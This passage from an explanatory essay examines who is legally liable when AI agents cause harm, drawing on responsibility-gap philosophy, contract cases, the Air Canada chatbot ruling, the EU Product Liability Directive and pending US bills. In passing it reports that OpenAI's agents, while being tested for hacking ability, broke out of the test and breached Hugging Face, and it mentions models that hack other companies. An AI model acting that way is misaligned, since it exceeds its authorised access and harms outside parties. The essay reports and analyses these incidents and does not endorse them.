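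A model can write a fluent apology for the gloves, but the apology has no effect unless someone changes the system. The model has no money to compensate the dentist. Deleting its weights would hardly be a punishment unless it has an interest in continuing. Even then, deletion might punish the wrong thing, because it is hard to say which part is the agent. American law avoids the problem by using "agent" in a different sense, to mean a person who acts on someone's behalf and owes duties to them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

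The philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out a problem with this position in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can fully do so, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned. The machine itself isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed. So for some harms, nobody can fairly be held responsible, which Matthias called a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, he wrote, neither the programmer nor the commanding officer can fairly be blamed, and the weapon itself cannot suffer punishment.

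Matthias requires too much control before holding anyone responsible. A developer that knows its agents will place 15 disastrous orders a day is responsible for releasing them, even if it could not have predicted any particular order. People decided to release the system, or to run a test without an alarm, and the risks were foreseeable. OpenAI could not have known that its agents would choose Hugging Face, but it was testing models for their ability to break into computers, so an attack on some computer outside the test was a realistic possibility.

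This answer works less well when many people each contribute a little. The developer may have tested the model reasonably, the deployer followed the developer's advice, and the user read the manual, yet their choices may still combine to cause a loss that none of them had good reason to expect. The Institute for Law & AI expects existing liability law to work well for AI in some respects, but warns that in others it may penalise the wrong parties and leave victims without compensation.

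Compensation is easier to assign than blame, because a legislature can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault. The main US statute on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If nobody at OpenAI intended the breach of Hugging Face, as seems likely, then perhaps no one committed a crime, even though a person who did the same thing might have. A civil claim for negligence could still succeed, because it doesn't require that intent.

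Another way to fill the gap would be to make the system a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage they cause. Lacking a mind need not rule this out, since companies are legal persons. But a company has assets and directors. If an AI agent had only $1,000, the people behind it could let it pay that in damages and then start another, so its legal status would mainly protect them. California has moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, state law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously.

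### The law in late 2026

For a quarter of a century, contract law has dealt with software that acts alone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without review by an individual. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. So the dental practice can't escape its order just because nobody approved the gloves. It might be able to if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that an order a hundred times the usual size was a mistake.

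But the supplier may be using software too, and then it is unclear who could have known. Singapore's highest court faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and let the trades stand. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but no programmer wrote a rule that led a language model to order 4,000 boxes. In 2024 the UN's commission on trade law adopted a model law that covers such unexpected actions, though it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the model law, if an automated system does something its user could not reasonably have expected, the other party may not rely on that action if it knew, or should have known, that the user could not have expected it.

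The best-known ruling on a language system concerns mediated harm. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could apply for the bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt bought the ticket himself, but he had no reason to trust one page of the website more than another, so his decision did not break the causal link between the chatbot's answer and his loss. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to an agent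 that books the ticket itself, because the customer then makes no decision that could break that link.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even without negligence. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. The directive also covers the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally, so someone could claim if an agent deleted their family photographs and they couldn't be restored for free. It would not compensate the dentist for the gloves. It would not have helped Hugging Face either, because only natural persons can claim, and one of the models behind the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never put on the market.

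In the United States, ordinary negligence law and state statutes apply for now. Congress is considering several proposals, which differ mainly in whom they make responsible. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems, with separate rules for developers and deployers. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, counts anyone who uses a system for personal purposes as a deployer. Yue would count as one, and OpenAI would have been both developer and deployer in July. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October Representative Lori Trahan presented the draft CLAIM Act, which covers developers' liability for harm caused by their agents. It would make it easier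 for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written model bills that assign liability in very different ways. Its product-liability bill would divide the loss among developers, distributors and deployers according to what each contributed. Under its strict-liability bill, victims of a catastrophe could claim from the developer without proving negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The institute would exempt deployers and users from this bill, and would hold a developer that releases its model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Dividing the loss is fairer when a deployer has removed a safeguard, but a single defendant is better for a victim who can't find out which company made the mistake.

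The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hugging Face was such a third party because it had no part in the test. Yue and the dentist were using the agents that harmed them, so they would have to rely on their contracts or other law.

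The word "unintended" raises the question on which Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree. By Hobbhahn's standard, the breach was plainly unintended. If intention meant only the stated objective, a developer might argue that the clause did not apply because its model had carried out the task, though this would come close to admitting that the developer had ordered the break-in. The case is harder when a customer tells an agent to attack a competitor, because the customer intends the attack and the developer does not. The final text will have to specify whose intention counts.

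The draft also includes civil penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, presents them as a response to models that break out of tests and hack other companies. Such penalties normally go to the government, so a victim would still need the liability clause to recover its losses. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, a company harmed by an agent that spring would probably have to sue for negligence and prove what the developer should have done differently.
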